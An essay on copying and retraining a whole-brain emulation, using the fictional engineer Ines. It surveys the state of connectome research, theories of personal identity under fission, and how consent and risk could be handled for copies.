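# Copying an Emulated Person and Training the Copy for a New Role: Consent, Welfare and Care

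## What it means to copy and retrain an emulated person

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of running a particular brain as software. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes the basic method as scanning the brain's structure in detail, building a software model of it, and running the model on suitable hardware, where it should behave essentially like the original brain. An emulated person, or emulation for short, is a human mind running in this way. Nobody has yet made one. Philosophers and futurists discuss emulation partly because anyone with the data and spare hardware could copy such a person, then train the copy for a different job while the first emulation carried on as before.

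### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines a simulation as a model that matches a system's outputs by any means. An emulation produces those outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the language model will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the diarist would find the memory itself or report that there is none.

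Work on emulating an animal's brain has three stages. While the animal is alive, researchers record the activity of its neurons, and switch some of them on or off to learn what effect they have. After the animal dies, they preserve its brain chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct the mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. In the last stage, modellers describe each neuron and connection mathematically and adjust the description until it reproduces the recorded activity. They test the model against recordings they didn't use for these adjustments, and by connecting it to a simulated or robotic body. Slicing destroys the brain, so a person emulated this way would not survive alongside the first emulation.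 Later copies would need no slicing, because they could be made by copying the emulation's data.

So far researchers have done this only in part, and only for small animals. They have complete wiring diagrams of the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and of several adult fruit flies. The largest, which Berg, Beckett and colleagues published in September 2026, maps a male fly's central nervous system and contains more than 166,000 neurons (Januszewski and Jain, *A connectomics milestone*, 2026). Zanichelli and colleagues report worm models that reproduce specific behaviours and fly models that reproduce the known dynamics of some circuits. By 2025, scanning in larval zebrafish had reached the proofreading stage, and researchers could image about a million cortical neurons at once in mice. No one had recorded the individual spikes of more than 90% of the neurons in any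 animal's brain at the same time. Most models also leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons respond.

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its model of about 140,000 neurons steers a virtual body towards food by taste, stops to groom off virtual dust, and eats. According to the company's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), learning, hunger and hormonal change are largely missing, vision barely affects what the fly does, and a handful of outgoing neurons only steer walking routines that engineers had trained separately to imitate real flies. That makes it hard to tell how much the wiring contributes. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, illustrated this problem by joining a worm's connectome to a fly's body and training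 the combination to walk, as described in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. In the same article, Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, agreed that the company's fly is not a full copy. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, wrote that nobody has uploaded a fly, because a connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of the cells.

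The lack of learning is the most serious of these gaps for retraining, because a model whose connections never change cannot be taught a job. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation, estimates that human emulation is a few decades away. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, say it is decades away "if ever", but add that other forms of AI could speed up the work.

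### Copying a running mind

The economist Robin Hanson gives the fullest picture of a society with emulated people, whom he calls "ems". In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes copying as easy once blank hardware is available. The copy begins with exactly the same memories and mental habits as the original, and has its own experiences from then on.

An operator *forks* an emulated person by recording the complete state of the emulation, then loading and running that record on a second machine. The state consists of the layout of the emulation's neurons, the strength of every connection, and the activity passing through them at that instant. The *original* is the branch that keeps the earlier role, and a *copy* is a branch that gets a new role, body or surroundings. Nothing else distinguishes them at the moment of the split.

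The original and the copy begin to differ almost at once. One hears a voice that the other does not, and each new input changes what later inputs bring to mind. Random hardware errors, or noise built into the neuron model, would make them differ even in identical surroundings. Two runs would stay the same only if the hardware were perfectly repeatable and the inputs perfectly matched. Even then, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, two runs of the same program contain twice as much conscious experience as one.

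An operator can also store the record without starting it. Such a *checkpoint* allows a *rollback*, which means stopping the emulation and restarting it from the earlier state, so that everything since is lost. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save a checkpoint at least every five minutes of *subjective time*, the time the emulation experiences, which can run faster or slower than calendar time. At a thousand times human speed, two subjective years would pass in about seventeen and a half hours.

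### Changing the copy's mind and body

A copy of an engineer starts with the engineer's memories but still has to learn a new role. *Retraining* changes the copy through experience, practice and teaching, as people change now. *Direct alteration* edits the software that runs its mind, without the copy learning anything. Hanson expects such editing to allow little more than a limited set of tweaks, because brains are complex and nobody understands them well enough to reorganise them usefully. Emulation does not supply that understanding, because it copies a mind without explaining how it works.

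Bradley and Saad imagine engineers with more power. Their fictional emulation, Emma, starts from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers. When her overseers dislike a pattern in her thinking, an automated process adjusts her neural parameters until the pattern disappears. Part of that process induces fear or stress whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. The example shows that the boundary between learning and editing can blur. Emma learns from the fear, in a sense, but the fear comes from an edit and isn't a response to anything in her surroundings.

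The new role may also come with a new body. A virtual body and everything it touches exist only in software, so they can speed up along with the mind. A physical machine feeds sensor readings into the emulated brain and turns the brain's outgoing signals into movement, but the world around it can't be sped up. Hanson estimates that faster minds find smaller bodies natural to control, and that a mind running at a thousand times human speed would suit a body about a millimetre tall. By the same proportion, a machine ten times the size of a human body would suit a mind running at about a tenth of human speed. A copy might therefore practise quickly in a virtual body and slow down to control a physical one.

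Somebody must also decide which nerve signals move which body part. For the virtual fly, Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly activity in particular neurons should affect turning or walking speed. They had real flies for comparison, but engineers connecting a human mind to a machine with more than two arms would have no such model. Either they would have to impose a scheme or the copy would have to learn one.

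Makers have a strong commercial motive to copy people because it provides cheap labour. Someone pays for training once and can then copy the result. If training costs *T* and running one worker costs *c*, then *N* workers copied after the training cost *T/N* + *c* each, and the first term shrinks towards zero as *N* grows. Hanson adds that trainees should vary widely and workers hardly at all, because it makes sense to train several and copy whoever does best. Bradley and Saad expect the same economics on the maker's side, since emulations would take far more computation to develop than to run.

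### Whether there is anyone to wrong

The working assumption is that a faithful emulation is conscious and has the moral status of a person, so its interests count for its own sake. If emulations instead feel nothing, a badly run retraining programme wastes money but hurts nobody.

Bostrom and Shulman tentatively accept substrate independence, the thesis that conscious experience depends on the right computational structures and processes, not on the material that carries them out. If that is true, a sufficiently exact emulation of a human brain would be conscious. They also suggest that a good theory of consciousness should help explain why people have the concept and talk about it as they do, and an emulation would reproduce the causes of that talk.

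Under the principle of substrate non-discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status even if one runs on silicon. The principle of ontogeny non-discrimination extends this to beings that differ only in how they came into existence, so an operator could not use a copy's origin as a file to justify treating it as a lesser person. Both principles assume that the beings have the same conscious experience, so neither establishes that an emulation is conscious. Equal moral status also does not require identical treatment in every respect. Bostrom and Shulman allow, for instance, that a law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to remove the incentive for making them.

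In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that it might be best to assume an emulated system "could have the same mental processes" as whatever it emulates. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he applies the same caution to emulated people, saying it is better to assume they have feelings and rights despite any remaining doubts. This advice is about how to act under uncertainty, so someone who thinks machine consciousness unlikely could still accept it.

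Eric Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, doubts that emulation would reproduce a mind at all. He compares three theories of what makes a mental state conscious. On the higher-order thought theory, a state is conscious when the mind has a thought about it. On global workspace theory, a state is conscious when it is available to many other processes, such as reasoning and speech. Both theories define consciousness by what a state does, so both allow for conscious software. Bostrom and Shulman expect the correct theory to be roughly of this kind. The biological theory, which Mandelbaum takes from the philosopher Ned Block, ties consciousness to the particular machinery of living neurons. If it is correct, no amount of detail would make a program conscious.

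One piece of Block's evidence is a memory experiment in which subjects briefly see twelve letters in three rows of four. If a cue picks out a row after the letters have vanished, they can name three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can name only three or four of the twelve. Block infers that they consciously saw all twelve but had access to only a few, so being conscious of something cannot be the same as having it available to report. Other philosophers dispute this reading, and Mandelbaum says only that the biological theory is still a serious possibility.

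His other main argument, which does not depend on that theory, is that emulators may have to copy far finer detail than they plan to. A connectome omits neuromodulators and hormones, yet drugs that act on these can calm or excite a person without changing the wiring. He adds that wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an emulation without feelings might want nothing, and perhaps believe nothing either. Hanson replied in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems* that two of the paper's three key claims are true but long familiar, and the third is false.

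The point about fine detail is a strong objection to the view that wiring alone is enough, and the virtual fly supports it. It does not apply to an emulation that is faithful by definition, because such an emulation includes whatever detail turns out to matter. The argument about wanting even gives the working assumption some support. If desire requires feeling, an emulation that pursued its own aims and refused unwelcome work would be showing signs of feeling. That leaves the biological theory, which no test of behaviour could rule out. Sandberg's rule is the better guide there, because the work lost by wrongly sparing a machine matters less than the years of misery a person could suffer if wrongly used.

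### The case of Ines

Ines is a fictional emulated marine engineer. A company asks her permission to make four copies of her and train them for two subjective years to run a many-armed machine that repairs equipment on the seabed. The original Ines would keep her present job. Suppose that 5% of such copies break down permanently. These numbers are made up for the arithmetic. No emulated people exist, so nobody could have measured a breakdown rate.

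With four copies, the expected number of permanent breakdowns is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. But the four copies start from the same mental state, so they share any weakness in it. In the extreme case, where either all four break down or none does, the chance of any breakdown falls to 5%, but a breakdown means losing all four. The expected number is 0.2 in both cases, so Ines cannot tell from it alone which of the two risks she would be accepting.

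## Deciding whether the copy is the same person

Whether a breakdown would happen to Ines or to somebody else depends on whether the copies would be the same person as her. Each would wake up remembering her childhood and her conversation with the company, and would sincerely call herself Ines. Philosophers call the splitting of one person into two or more *fission*. Most of their arguments about it concern imagined cases of divided brains and teleporters, but they apply to a copied emulation with little change.

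### Why one person cannot be two

Two things are qualitatively identical if they are exactly alike, as two new paperbacks of the same novel might be. They are numerically identical only if they are one thing, as the morning star and the evening star are. If one thing is numerically identical to each of two others, those two are also identical to each other. So if Ines before the fork is both the original afterwards and one of the copies, the original and that copy are one person. But the original may be asleep while the copy practises on a simulated seabed, and nobody can be asleep and awake at once, so Ines cannot be both.

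Ines might still be one of them, but nothing in their minds makes one a better candidate than the others. Olson makes this point in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* about a person uploaded into two computers. If having Ines's memories and character, and having got them from her, is enough to make someone Ines, then the original and all four copies qualify.

Many philosophers who explain personal identity by psychology therefore add a non-branching clause, which says that a later person is you if she is psychologically continuous with you and nobody else is. Under this clause, neither the original nor any copy would be Ines, so forking her would end her life even though the original would notice nothing. Olson finds this hard to take seriously. For all he knows, Martians are scanning his brain and starting a copy right now, in which case he would cease to exist mid-sentence and a new person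 would finish the thought. The clause has a more realistic consequence for an emulated person, since anyone who stole one of Ines's checkpoints and ran it on another continent would end her life without touching her machine.

The company also couldn't settle the matter by calling the copies replicas. Olson imagines two societies that each hold a scan of Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants a replica to question, to spare the man himself, while the Austrian society wants to bring Wittgenstein back. Both would load the same data into the same sort of computer, and neither could do anything differently to get the result it wanted. The engineers who load Ines's record would likewise have no way to make the result a replica rather than Ines herself.

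### Continuity without identity

In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, the philosopher Derek Parfit accepts that a person who divides is neither of the resulting people, but denies that this is bad news. He argues that what people should care about in survival is a psychological relation, known as Relation R, that can hold between one person and several later ones. On his view, Ines's relation to each branch is as good as survival because Relation R holds in full between her and each of them.

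Parfit builds both parts of Relation R from direct psychological relations, such as those between an experience and the later memory of it, between an intention and the act that carries it out, and between different expressions of a lasting character trait. *Psychological connectedness* is the holding of particular direct relations over time. It has degrees, because these relations can vary in number and strength. *Psychological continuity* is an overlapping chain of direct relations in which every link has some required strength. It has no degrees, because such a chain either exists or doesn't. Parfit (1973) had earlier used the example of a day that he can no longer remember. A chain of days, each remembered on the next, may still connect him to it indirectly.

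Two years of training would weaken connectedness without breaking continuity. Suppose, for illustration, that a copy keeps 97% of her direct relations from one month to the next, and that continuity requires her to keep at least 50%. Every month is well above that threshold, so continuity holds throughout. Connectedness with the Ines who agreed to the fork is 0.97ⁿ after *n* months, which drops just below 50% in month 23 and is about 48% at the end. By then the copy has forgotten much of her old job, given up some plans and learned to think as someone with more than two arms. The original changes too, but among the same colleagues, and if the copies train at a thousand times human speed, she will have lived through less than a day.

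Parfit thinks it can be rational to care less about a later self who will share fewer of one's present hopes, plans and loves. Ines might therefore care a great deal about the copies as they wake and less about the repair workers they will become. This reasoning concerns how much she cares about her own future and does not reduce what the company owes a copy, who can suffer as much in month 24 as on the first day.

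The same reasoning affects how we should understand deleting a copy. *A response* (Parfit, 1987) discusses the Branch-Line Case, in which a person lives for a while alongside a replica and then dies. Parfit holds that this death is about as good as ordinary survival, because the replica carries on the person's memories and character. A copy of Ines deleted after an hour would lose an hour that the original never had, much as a patient loses the hour before an anaesthetic. After two years the loss would be far greater, because no surviving branch would remember the training or the friends the copy made during it.

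### Several people from the start

David Lewis wanted to keep the common-sense belief that identity is what matters while agreeing with Parfit about Relation R. He treated a person as a series of short-lived stages joined by that relation. Two people can share some of their stages, as two railway lines can share a stretch of track before they diverge. On this account, five people shared Ines's life until the fork and lived separate lives after it. No one person becomes two, so the account is consistent with the logic of identity.

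It sounds odd to say that five people are sitting at Ines's desk. Uzquiano, in *Survival and Identity*, explains how Lewis can make this less odd by counting people who are identical at a time as one. Two people are identical-at-*t* if both exist at *t* and they share the same stage at *t*. Counted this way, there is one Ines today and there will be five after the fork. Some of the oddness remains, because on Lewis's strict count the number of people at the desk today depends on what the company does next year. Parfit compares this to claiming that East and West Germany were different nations even before 1945.

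Parfit's main objection is that Lewis secures survival for the wrong person. Two of the five, Olga and Kim, share one stage before the fork, after which Olga is the original and Kim is a copy. Suppose Olga dies soon afterwards and Kim lives on for decades. Kim's later stages are R-related to the stage they shared, so if Relation R is what matters, Olga has what matters in survival. But those later stages belong to Kim and not to Olga, so if identity is what matters, Olga does not have it. Because these answers conflict, Parfit concludes that Lewis must choose between them.

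Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replied that Olga could not have wanted her own survival in particular. Before the fork, one brain or one running program does the thinking for both women, and a single thought cannot be both a selfish wish on Olga's behalf and a different one on Kim's. They can only have a plural wish, either the weak wish that at least one of them survives or the strong wish that all of them do. Lewis thinks people have the weak wish. He cites a kind of survival insurance from a novel by Justin Leiber, in which a company records your mind from time to time and plays the latest recording into a new body if you die. He argues that anyone who would be fairly content with that has mainly the weak wish.

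Lewis's answer works well before the fork, when there is only one train of thought, but less well afterwards. A copy who is breaking down in month 15 has her own thoughts and can want her own recovery without any confusion about who she means. If all four copies broke down but the original stayed well, the weak wish would still come true, which would be little comfort to the copies.

Lewis also differs from most psychological theorists about long lives. *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) explains that the standard theory allows a future person to be you even if no direct psychological connection remains between you, whereas Lewis requires connectedness. On his theory, a body that lived long enough to lose that connectedness would become a different person's body. Two years of training would be too short for this to happen to a copy. But a copy running at a thousand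 times human speed would live through a thousand subjective years in one calendar year, so on Lewis's theory she could become someone else without being copied again.

### One winner, or several

Under Robert Nozick's closest continuer theory, a later person is Ines if she grew out of Ines and no one else at that time continues Ines as closely. The original keeps Ines's machine, job and friends, so she is arguably the closest continuer, and the copies would be new people. In an exact tie, nobody would be Ines. If the company shut the original down at the instant of the fork and ran a single copy, that copy would be Ines.

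This matches what many people would say about the ordinary case, but it has the strange consequence that an operator could change who a copy is by switching off a machine in another building, although the copy herself would be exactly the same either way. Olson points out that Parfit's arguments assume the opposite, that what matters to a person cannot depend on such outside facts.

On Michael Cerullo's theory of branching identity, a person's consciousness continues in every branch that has at least half of her psychological structure at the moment of the split. He bases this threshold on medical cases. People can survive losing one hemisphere of the brain, and he believes that when surgeons cut the connections between the hemispheres, each has its own consciousness. Every branch of Ines has all of her psychological structure, so her consciousness would continue in all five. Cerullo avoids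 the contradiction about *x*, *y* and *z* because he uses "identity" to mean the continuation of conscious experience, which he thinks can branch, rather than numerical identity.

One of his arguments is a thought experiment in which engineers switch parts of a person's mind between neurons and exact electronic substitutes every 30 milliseconds or so. If only one version could carry on her consciousness, new people would keep coming into existence halfway through a thought, and no one, including them, could detect it. Carboncopies' later *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* defends branching identity for someone who stays awake during uploading and keeps her brain. It opposes the common belief that her stream of consciousness stays in her brain while a new one starts in the computer.

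The argument makes it hard to believe that consciousness stays with one branch for no detectable reason, but it gives less support to the idea that an experience actually continues in several. Each copy of Ines would feel that she had carried on from before, whether or not she had, so her testimony could not settle whether Cerullo or Parfit is right. They disagree less than one might expect about what happens after copying. Cerullo accepts that the branches become different selves as soon as their experiences differ. He advises people who want to extend their lives by uploading to have the brain destroyed in the process, because a biological branch left behind would still die.

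### Views that tie a person to matter

Olson thinks the deeper objection to uploading, which applies even without branching, is that people seem to be material things, most obviously animals. A material thing can replace all its matter gradually, as a body does, but it cannot lose all of it at once and continue elsewhere. Scanning a brain moves only information and leaves the animal where it was, perhaps dead. On this view, the woman whose brain the engineers scanned died, and the emulated Ines was a new person who began with her memories, however alike the two were.

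Animalism, the view that each of us is a biological organism, does not determine who an emulation is once she exists. If the emulated Ines is a material thing at all, she is most obviously some part of the hardware running her. In that case the original, who stays on that hardware, remains Ines, and the copies are new people. But moving Ines to a new server would then end her, just as scanning ended the woman she was scanned from, and a society of emulated people would presumably move them routinely.

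One solution is to say that a person is a pattern, which can exist in many places. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, and that a person could then have many instances, as a book has many copies. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* also allows branching, by distinguishing a type from its tokens, like a word from its printings. Olson objects that patterns never change. If you rearrange a square of chairs into a circle, the chairs take on a new pattern, but the square pattern has not become round. People do change, so a person can at most be a particular instance of a pattern. This objection has some force in Ines's case, since the training is meant to change the copy. And even if "Ines" names a type, the separate instances, not the type, get tired or frightened.

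Olson also offers a test of what people really care about. He imagines kidnappers who harmlessly scan your brain, create a computer person with your mind, and make you choose which of you they will torture. If uploading preserved what matters, you should be indifferent, but Olson would much rather they tortured the computer person, even if he were completely selfish. He isn't very confident about this and says he may be wrong about his own interests.

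The test is less decisive for someone who is already an emulation. Suppose an operator pauses Ines, loads her record onto five new machines and draws lots to decide which branch keeps the old job. None of the five has her old hardware, and she has no living body to identify with instead. If she knew that one of the five would suffer, she would seem to have no selfish reason to care which. Olson may be reacting to the loss of a body, which an ordinary fork of an emulation does not involve.

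### What philosophers and other people believe

The latest PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers dates from 2020, and 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited completed it. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 1,575 answered a question on whether a person survives teletransportation that uses new matter. Of these, 35.2% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 40.1% that the person dies. On mind uploading, described as replacing a brain with a digital emulation, 27.5% of 1,016 chose survival and 54.2% chose death. PhilPeople lists a further 25.5% of answers to the first question and 18.8% to the second only as "other".

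These figures bear on whether the first emulated Ines was the woman whose brain the engineers scanned. They don't show what philosophers think about copying someone who is already software, because neither question covered that. Some philosophers may also have chosen "death" because they doubt an emulation would be conscious. In the same survey, the psychological view of personal identity was the most popular, with 43.7%, compared with 19.1% for the biological view, so many philosophers who reject survival by uploading probably don't hold the biological view.

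Psychologists have asked people whether duplicates are the same person, with conflicting results. *Personal identity and persisting as many* (2018) describes studies in which participants consistently judged that the same person existed in two places at once. *Is personal identity intransitive?* reports experiments in which most participants stopped making such judgements once they had any reason to favour one individual over the other. Ines's case would give them a reason, since one branch keeps her job and her friends. The second result suggests that her colleagues would treat the original as the real Ines, and the copies might have to accept that, but neither result shows who the copies are.

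### What the answer changes for Ines

Ines can think about the company's request differently under each view. The table covers the case where the original keeps running and a copy has finished her two years of training.

| View | Who the copy is | Forking is more like | Deleting the copy is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit: Relation R | Not Ines, but as good as her survival at the split | A choice about one's own future, less so as training goes on | Close to a death; soon after the split, closer to a loss of memory |
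| Lewis: shared stages | One of five people who shared a past | A choice about one's own future, made jointly | The death of one of the five |
| Nozick: closest continuer | A new person | Having a child | A death |
| Cerullo: branching identity | Ines, in a separate stream of experience | A choice about one's own future, several times over | The death of a separate self |
| Olson: material continuity | A new person | Having a child | A death |

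The comparison with a child is loose, because a copy starts as an adult, with a profession and memories of a life that, on these views, somebody else lived. She may also miss people who regard the original as the only Ines.

Who bears the risk also depends on the view. On Nozick's view, or on one that ties Ines to her hardware, her own chance of a breakdown from the training is zero, and all of the expected 0.2 breakdowns happen to other people. If she regards all five branches equally as her future, the average risk per branch is 4 × 5% ÷ 5, or 4%. A person may reasonably accept a 4% risk to herself for work she believes in. Imposing a 5% risk on each of four other people requires a much better reason, and their resemblance to her does not provide one.

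The company has some duties to the copy whichever view is right. The views differ on how a copy is related to an earlier person, but not on whether she can be in pain or want to stop. The company owes her what it would owe any other adult in its power if she is a new person, and what it owed Ines if she is Ines. Agreeing to a job does not take away anyone's right to decent treatment. Whatever weight her earlier consent may carry, the company must avoid making her suffer needlessly, tell her truthfully what she is and how she came to exist, and take her complaints seriously. It also needs a far stronger reason to delete her than the fact that another Ines is still running, because after two years deleting her would be close to killing her, even on Parfit's view.

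Since Ines can't be sure which view is right, she has good reason to apply the stricter standard and treat the copies as other people. If they turn out to be her own future, she will have been too careful with herself and may have turned down work she would have enjoyed. If she makes the opposite mistake, she will have risked four other people's sanity, thinking it was her own.

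## Getting consent before the split

If the copies are other people, as Ines has good reason to assume, she is agreeing to two years of work that others will do. The copies can't consent in advance because they don't exist until the fork, and by the time they can answer, someone has already decided to start them. Before the fork, the company can therefore ask only Ines, who may lose nothing by saying yes because, as the original, she goes back to her old job.

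Ordinarily, the person who consents to a risky job is the one who takes the risk. A diver who signs a contract in March will be the one underwater in June, so she has a strong reason to read it carefully. To protect the copies, the company must either give Ines a similar reason to be careful or ask the copies for their consent as well.

### Agreeing to every role

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes a procedure that relies on the branches being identical until the split. Someone offers an established emulation a new life for a copy of her, and she can ask about the copy's job, location and friends. She then reads a description of all the roles that will exist after the split, including her present one, and approves or rejects the whole set. She should approve only if she is willing to take any of the roles. Each branch learns its role immediately after the copying.

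The procedure resembles the rule that one child cuts the cake and another chooses first, which gives the cutter a reason to make even the smallest slice acceptable. Similarly, Ines would have a reason to bargain over the seabed job as if it were her own. The veto may also matter to the copies later, because each will remember having held it. Hanson expects emulations who can veto copies to feel more ownership of their existence.

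Willingness to take any of the roles is a stricter condition than willingness to gamble on which role one gets. Suppose, with invented scores, that four branches get lives worth 10 each and the fifth gets a miserable life worth −20. The average is (4 × 10 − 20) ÷ 5 = 4, so someone who looked only at averages might accept. Hanson's condition rules this out, because nobody would willingly take the fifth role.

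The weakness is that the company can't observe whether Ines is willing. She could sign her approval of all five roles while privately picturing herself at her old desk.

### Four branches in five

With one original and four copies, four of the five branches will get the new role. Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to tell Ines that she therefore has an 80% chance of waking up as a trainee repair worker. Most of their debate concerns the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, according to which the whole world repeatedly branches, but several of the arguments also apply to copying a person.

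In *Time, Quantum Mechanics, and Probability*, Simon Saunders defends talk of probability when a person divides. He argues that someone about to divide in two shouldn't expect oblivion, because two people will carry on from her, and can't expect to be both at once, because they won't share a mind. She should therefore expect to become one or the other, and consider them equally likely if the division is perfectly symmetrical. By this reasoning, Ines has a one in five chance of becoming each branch.

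Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, replies that a person can be uncertain only about a fact she doesn't know. Ines knows that one branch will keep the job and four will not, and that she is related to all five in the same way. Asking which one she will become wrongly assumes that there is only one answer. She should be certain that she will become each of them. Greaves replaces probability with care, meaning the weight Ines gives each successor's interests when she decides.

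Greaves argues that on many-worlds physics it makes no sense to care equally about every branch, because the number of branches depends on an arbitrary choice of how finely to divide them. Ines doesn't have that problem, since anyone can count five running emulations. If she gives each a fifth of her concern, the four in the new role get four fifths of the total, and she will make the same decisions as if she believed she had an 80% chance of ending up in that role.

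She might still give the old job and the new one a probability of one half each, because they are the only two kinds of outcome. *Objective and Subjective Solomonoff Probabilities in Quantum Mechanics* (2018) argues against this reasoning with a machine that makes three copies of a person and destroys the original. Two copies see a dead cat and one sees a live cat. The probability of seeing the live cat should be one third, because the three copies really exist and the two categories are only a way of sorting them.

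After the fork, each branch faces a more ordinary kind of uncertainty until she learns her role. *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (2021) reports Adam Elga's conclusion that if researchers duplicate a man named Al in his sleep, whoever wakes up should think it equally likely that he is Al or the duplicate. In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) denies that reason requires this. In one of her examples, experimenters make two copies of a woman, destroy the original, and dye one copy's hair blue and the other's green. Before seeing her hair, each copy may wonder which she is, but no physical process put "her" into one body instead of the other, so her degree of belief has nothing to track. Adlam thinks that any consistent assignment of probabilities is allowed, and that the odds a person accepts in a bet reflect only her goals. If each of Ines's five branches wanted to maximize their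 combined winnings, she would bet as though she had an 80% chance of being a copy.

Uncertainty that arises after the split can't directly guide a decision made before it. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) reports a similar objection by the philosopher David Albert to many-worlds physics, that this uncertainty comes "too late in the game". Greaves accepts a partial answer, which is that it is rational to adopt a strategy before the split if it will be rational afterward and no relevant information arrives in the meantime.

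The dispute matters less for consent than for physics, because Hanson's condition doesn't depend on a probability. Under that condition, Ines must find every role acceptable, whether the chance of the new role is four in five or one in five. But counting the branches helps guard against wishful thinking. If Ines spends the evening before the fork thinking about her usual morning, she will have prepared for only one of the five branches.

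### The copy who expected to be the original

Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)* describes someone who neglects this preparation. A digital person with a deadline hires a company to make a temporary copy, half listens to the explanation, and goes to bed. The copy wakes alone in a pleasant hotel room and joins a video call, where the original asks for the first half of a report. The copy realises that their entire life is supposed to be spent writing it, and protests, "I didn't want to BE the copy!" The copy later admits to having imagined being the permanent one.

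The original and the copy remember the same conversation with the company, including that they weren't paying attention. The copy has learned only which of them has which role, and that is enough to change its answer from yes to no. By Hanson's standard, the person who hired the company wasn't ready to fork.

Reading from the company's notes, the original tries to persuade the copy by promising a day's work, dinner with favourite people at a favourite restaurant, and then sleep. Tomorrow someone will wake up with all the same memories except those of one day, which the original suggests is no different from an ordinary night. The copy asks what will happen after a refusal. There will be no dinner, and the copy will spend the day in the hotel room and the few streets around it, then go to sleep with the same result. The copy fears that ending, and refusing would avoid only the work on the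 report.

When the copy still refuses, the original offers *retirement*, which means living on after the task at a slow, cheap speed. The copy wouldn't notice the slowness among other retired people, including copies of many friends, but might need a new job and a slightly different social circle. The offer holds only if the copy does the work and they meet the deadline, so a copy who must finish a report to go on existing has little real choice about writing it.

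Only the last offer lets the copy really refuse the work. The copy may stay in the same community at normal speed, living as the original's identical twin, but neither of them may ever make a temporary copy again. That condition is reasonable because it threatens nobody's life and takes a service away from two people who have shown that they are unsuited to it. If the original had begun with this offer, agreeing to any of the others would have been meaningful consent. Instead, it comes after two worse offers, an appeal to the people who are counting on them, and a reminder that they signed up for this, and a more timid copy would have given in before hearing it.

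Karnofsky explains that the inattention helps make the sketch vivid. He expects most people to imagine such a conversation before deciding, and suggests that the company could require consultations. Ines could rehearse the conversation with an adviser, who would tell her that she is the copy and ask what she wants to do next. This would probably reveal whether she had agreed without enough thought, but it can't guarantee how she will react when she really is the copy.

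Because her copies face two years of work instead of a day, they need the good option from the start. A copy who refuses should keep running at normal speed, in a body she is used to, with companionship and an income, whether or not she ever works for the company. Before the fork, the company would have to set aside enough money to do this for all four copies, because they wake in the same mental state and hear the same news, so if one refuses, the others probably will too. For the same reason, agreement from all four gives the company little more reassurance than agreement from one.

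The original shouldn't be the one who asks the copy for consent. In Karnofsky's sketch, the original has a deadline to meet and loses a privilege if the copy keeps refusing. An independent person with nothing to gain from either answer would be better.

### What Ines can know beforehand

Even if Ines prepares carefully, she may be unable to imagine what the job is like. The philosopher L. A. Paul studies *transformative experiences*, which teach people something they could not have learned any other way and change what they care about. In one of her examples, you are offered the chance to become a vampire. You can't know beforehand what a vampire's life is like, and your friends who have become vampires all recommend it, but they now judge it by a vampire's tastes. Paul argues that people can't make such choices as they usually would, by imagining each outcome and estimating how much they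 would like it. They can still choose based on whether they want to discover what the new life is like.

That solution suits someone who will have the experience herself. Only the copies, not the original Ines, will find out how it feels to control a many-armed machine on the seabed. Her curiosity is therefore a poor reason to send somebody else, even if it might be a good reason to go herself.

Ines can learn a little about the job by spending a few weeks in a simulation of the machine before she answers. She would find out whether the extra arms make her feel sick or clumsy, though not what two years would do to her. Hanson expects emulations to get a good picture of their own future by watching older copies in the same job. The first copies in a new job have nobody to watch, but the company could start by making just one. Running at a thousand times human speed, that copy would finish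 her training within a day, and Ines could speak to her before deciding about the other three.

Ines should be careful with this copy's testimony for the same reason she should be careful with a vampire's. If the copy says she loves the work, the training may have given her the tastes that make her love it. It would be more useful to ask the copy how she sleeps, what she misses, how often she has wanted to stop, and what happened when she said so.

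Starting with one copy also reduces the danger. At the invented 5% breakdown rate, starting all four copies together gives 0.2 expected breakdowns. Suppose instead that the company trains one and cancels the rest if she breaks down. If the four share a hidden weakness, so that either all of them would break down or none would, the expected number falls to 0.05. If their breakdowns are independent, it falls only to 0.05 + 0.95 × 3 × 0.05, or about 0.19. Ines can't tell in advance which case applies, but the delay is less than a day, so she has good reason to insist on starting with one copy, though that copy still has to begin without a guide.

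The company should also give Ines the combined risk for the four copies she is authorising. Each copy has a 5% risk of permanent breakdown. If their risks are independent, the chance that at least one breaks down is about 18.5%: 17.1% for exactly one and 1.4% for two or more. A consent form that gave only the 5% figure would understate the chance that her decision leads to a permanent breakdown by a factor of nearly four.

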